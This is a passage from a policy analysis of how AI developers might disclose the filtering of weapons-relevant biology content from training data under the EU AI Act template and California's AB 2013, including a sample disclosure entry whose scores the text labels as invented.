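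For most developers, disclosing the first four levels offers the best balance. Outsiders can then learn what the filter was for and whether it worked, and neither the commercial nor the security argument against disclosing these levels is strong. Developers can share more sensitive details with regulators or vetted researchers. For example, researchers have to apply for access to the biology documents from which O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords. Hattingh accepts that such controlled disclosure could meet part of the public's interest in training data.

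Brackwater could reach the fourth level in field 3.3, the optional field on data processing. The test scores in this sample entry are invented.

> Before pretraining, we removed text that could help someone develop biological weapons. This was about 0.5 percent of the text we had collected, and most of it was lawful scientific writing. We also did not crawl certain websites for the same reason, and the 0.5 percent does not include their text. To test the filter, we trained two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the filtered model scored 28 percent and the unfiltered model scored 45 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. Both models scored 61 percent on general science. We did not repeat this comparison at the size of the released model. The released model may give incomplete answers about some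 dangerous pathogens, but it can still use information about them that a user or a search tool supplies.

The entry names no website, dataset or search term, and a rival couldn't rebuild the filter from it. It does include the unfiltered model's score, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the low score came from the filter or from the small size of the test models. The last sentence gives researchers and customers the warning they need most. It also connects the entry to the freedom of science. That is one of the rights the summary is meant to support, so the connection helps to justify using this field.

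Brackwater would have to keep records to support these figures, because the AI Office can check whether the summary is accurate. That is a burden, but a company that tested its filter properly should already have the records.

### California's AB 2013

California's law comes closer than the EU template to requiring developers to disclose hazard filtering. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires them to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics. One topic is "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", including the intended purpose. This isn't limited to illegal content, so it covers removing virology papers to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

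Johnston is right, up to a point, that the law ignores dangerous material and its filtering. It doesn't mention weapons or require a description of the filter. *AB 2013 (Irwin)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier, stronger version of the bill, lists "a description of any cleaning" among the required information. Under the final wording, a developer could try to comply by writing that it cleaned its data "to improve quality and safety", but it is uncertain whether that is specific enough.

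xAI objects to the question about purpose in particular. As part of its argument that the law violates its freedom of speech, it contends that the state is forcing it to express opinions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that there is nothing controversial about why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but scientists may well disagree about which virology papers are too dangerous to keep.

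A disclosure law that specifically named dangerous content might be easier to challenge. The same appeals court ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated specific categories of disfavoured content. The brief distinguishes AB 2013 from that law partly on the ground that AB 2013 concerns factual product information. A requirement to disclose weapons filtering could still count as factual if it covered only what a company removed, not whether the company was right to remove it.

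AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, but xAI's challenge to the law on that ground has not succeeded so far. The district court refused in March 2026 to block the law for xAI. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found the trade secret claim too abstract. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November and that developers must comply in the meantime.

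### Could the Commission widen the template?

The Commission can change the template without amending the AI Act. In paragraph 34 of the explanatory notice, it says it will monitor how the template works and review it where necessary, in light of practical experience and technological, social and market developments. More evidence that filtering makes open-weight models safer could be a reason for a review, as could summaries that repeatedly leave field 3.3 empty.

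Blankvoort and colleagues make the best-developed recommendations for revising the template, but none of the six deals with dangerous content or filters for it. The recommendations include a central website for all summaries, workshops to test each field with the people who would use it, and links between some sections and duties under other laws, such as data protection law. Warso and colleagues' 2024 proposal is a better model because it covered filtering methods, but the Commission had it before finishing the template and adopted something narrower.

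A modest change would be to require every provider to answer yes or no to whether it removed lawful content to limit dangerous capabilities and, if so, to list the topics. The current field is optional, so a company that filters nothing can avoid saying so. A compulsory question would close that gap and reduce the disadvantage for companies that do filter. A company that describes the gaps in its model's knowledge may now look worse than a competitor that leaves the field blank.

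The Commission would have to explain how the question fits Article 53(1)(d), which concerns the content used for training, and recital 107, which ties the summary to people's rights. Field 3.2 is a useful precedent because it already covers content that providers remove. The link to rights is harder to show for lawful papers. The Commission could rely on paragraph 11 of its notice, which connects the summary to researchers' freedom to study a model's limitations. But a provider could object that a question designed to protect the public from weapons has little to do with the right to do research.
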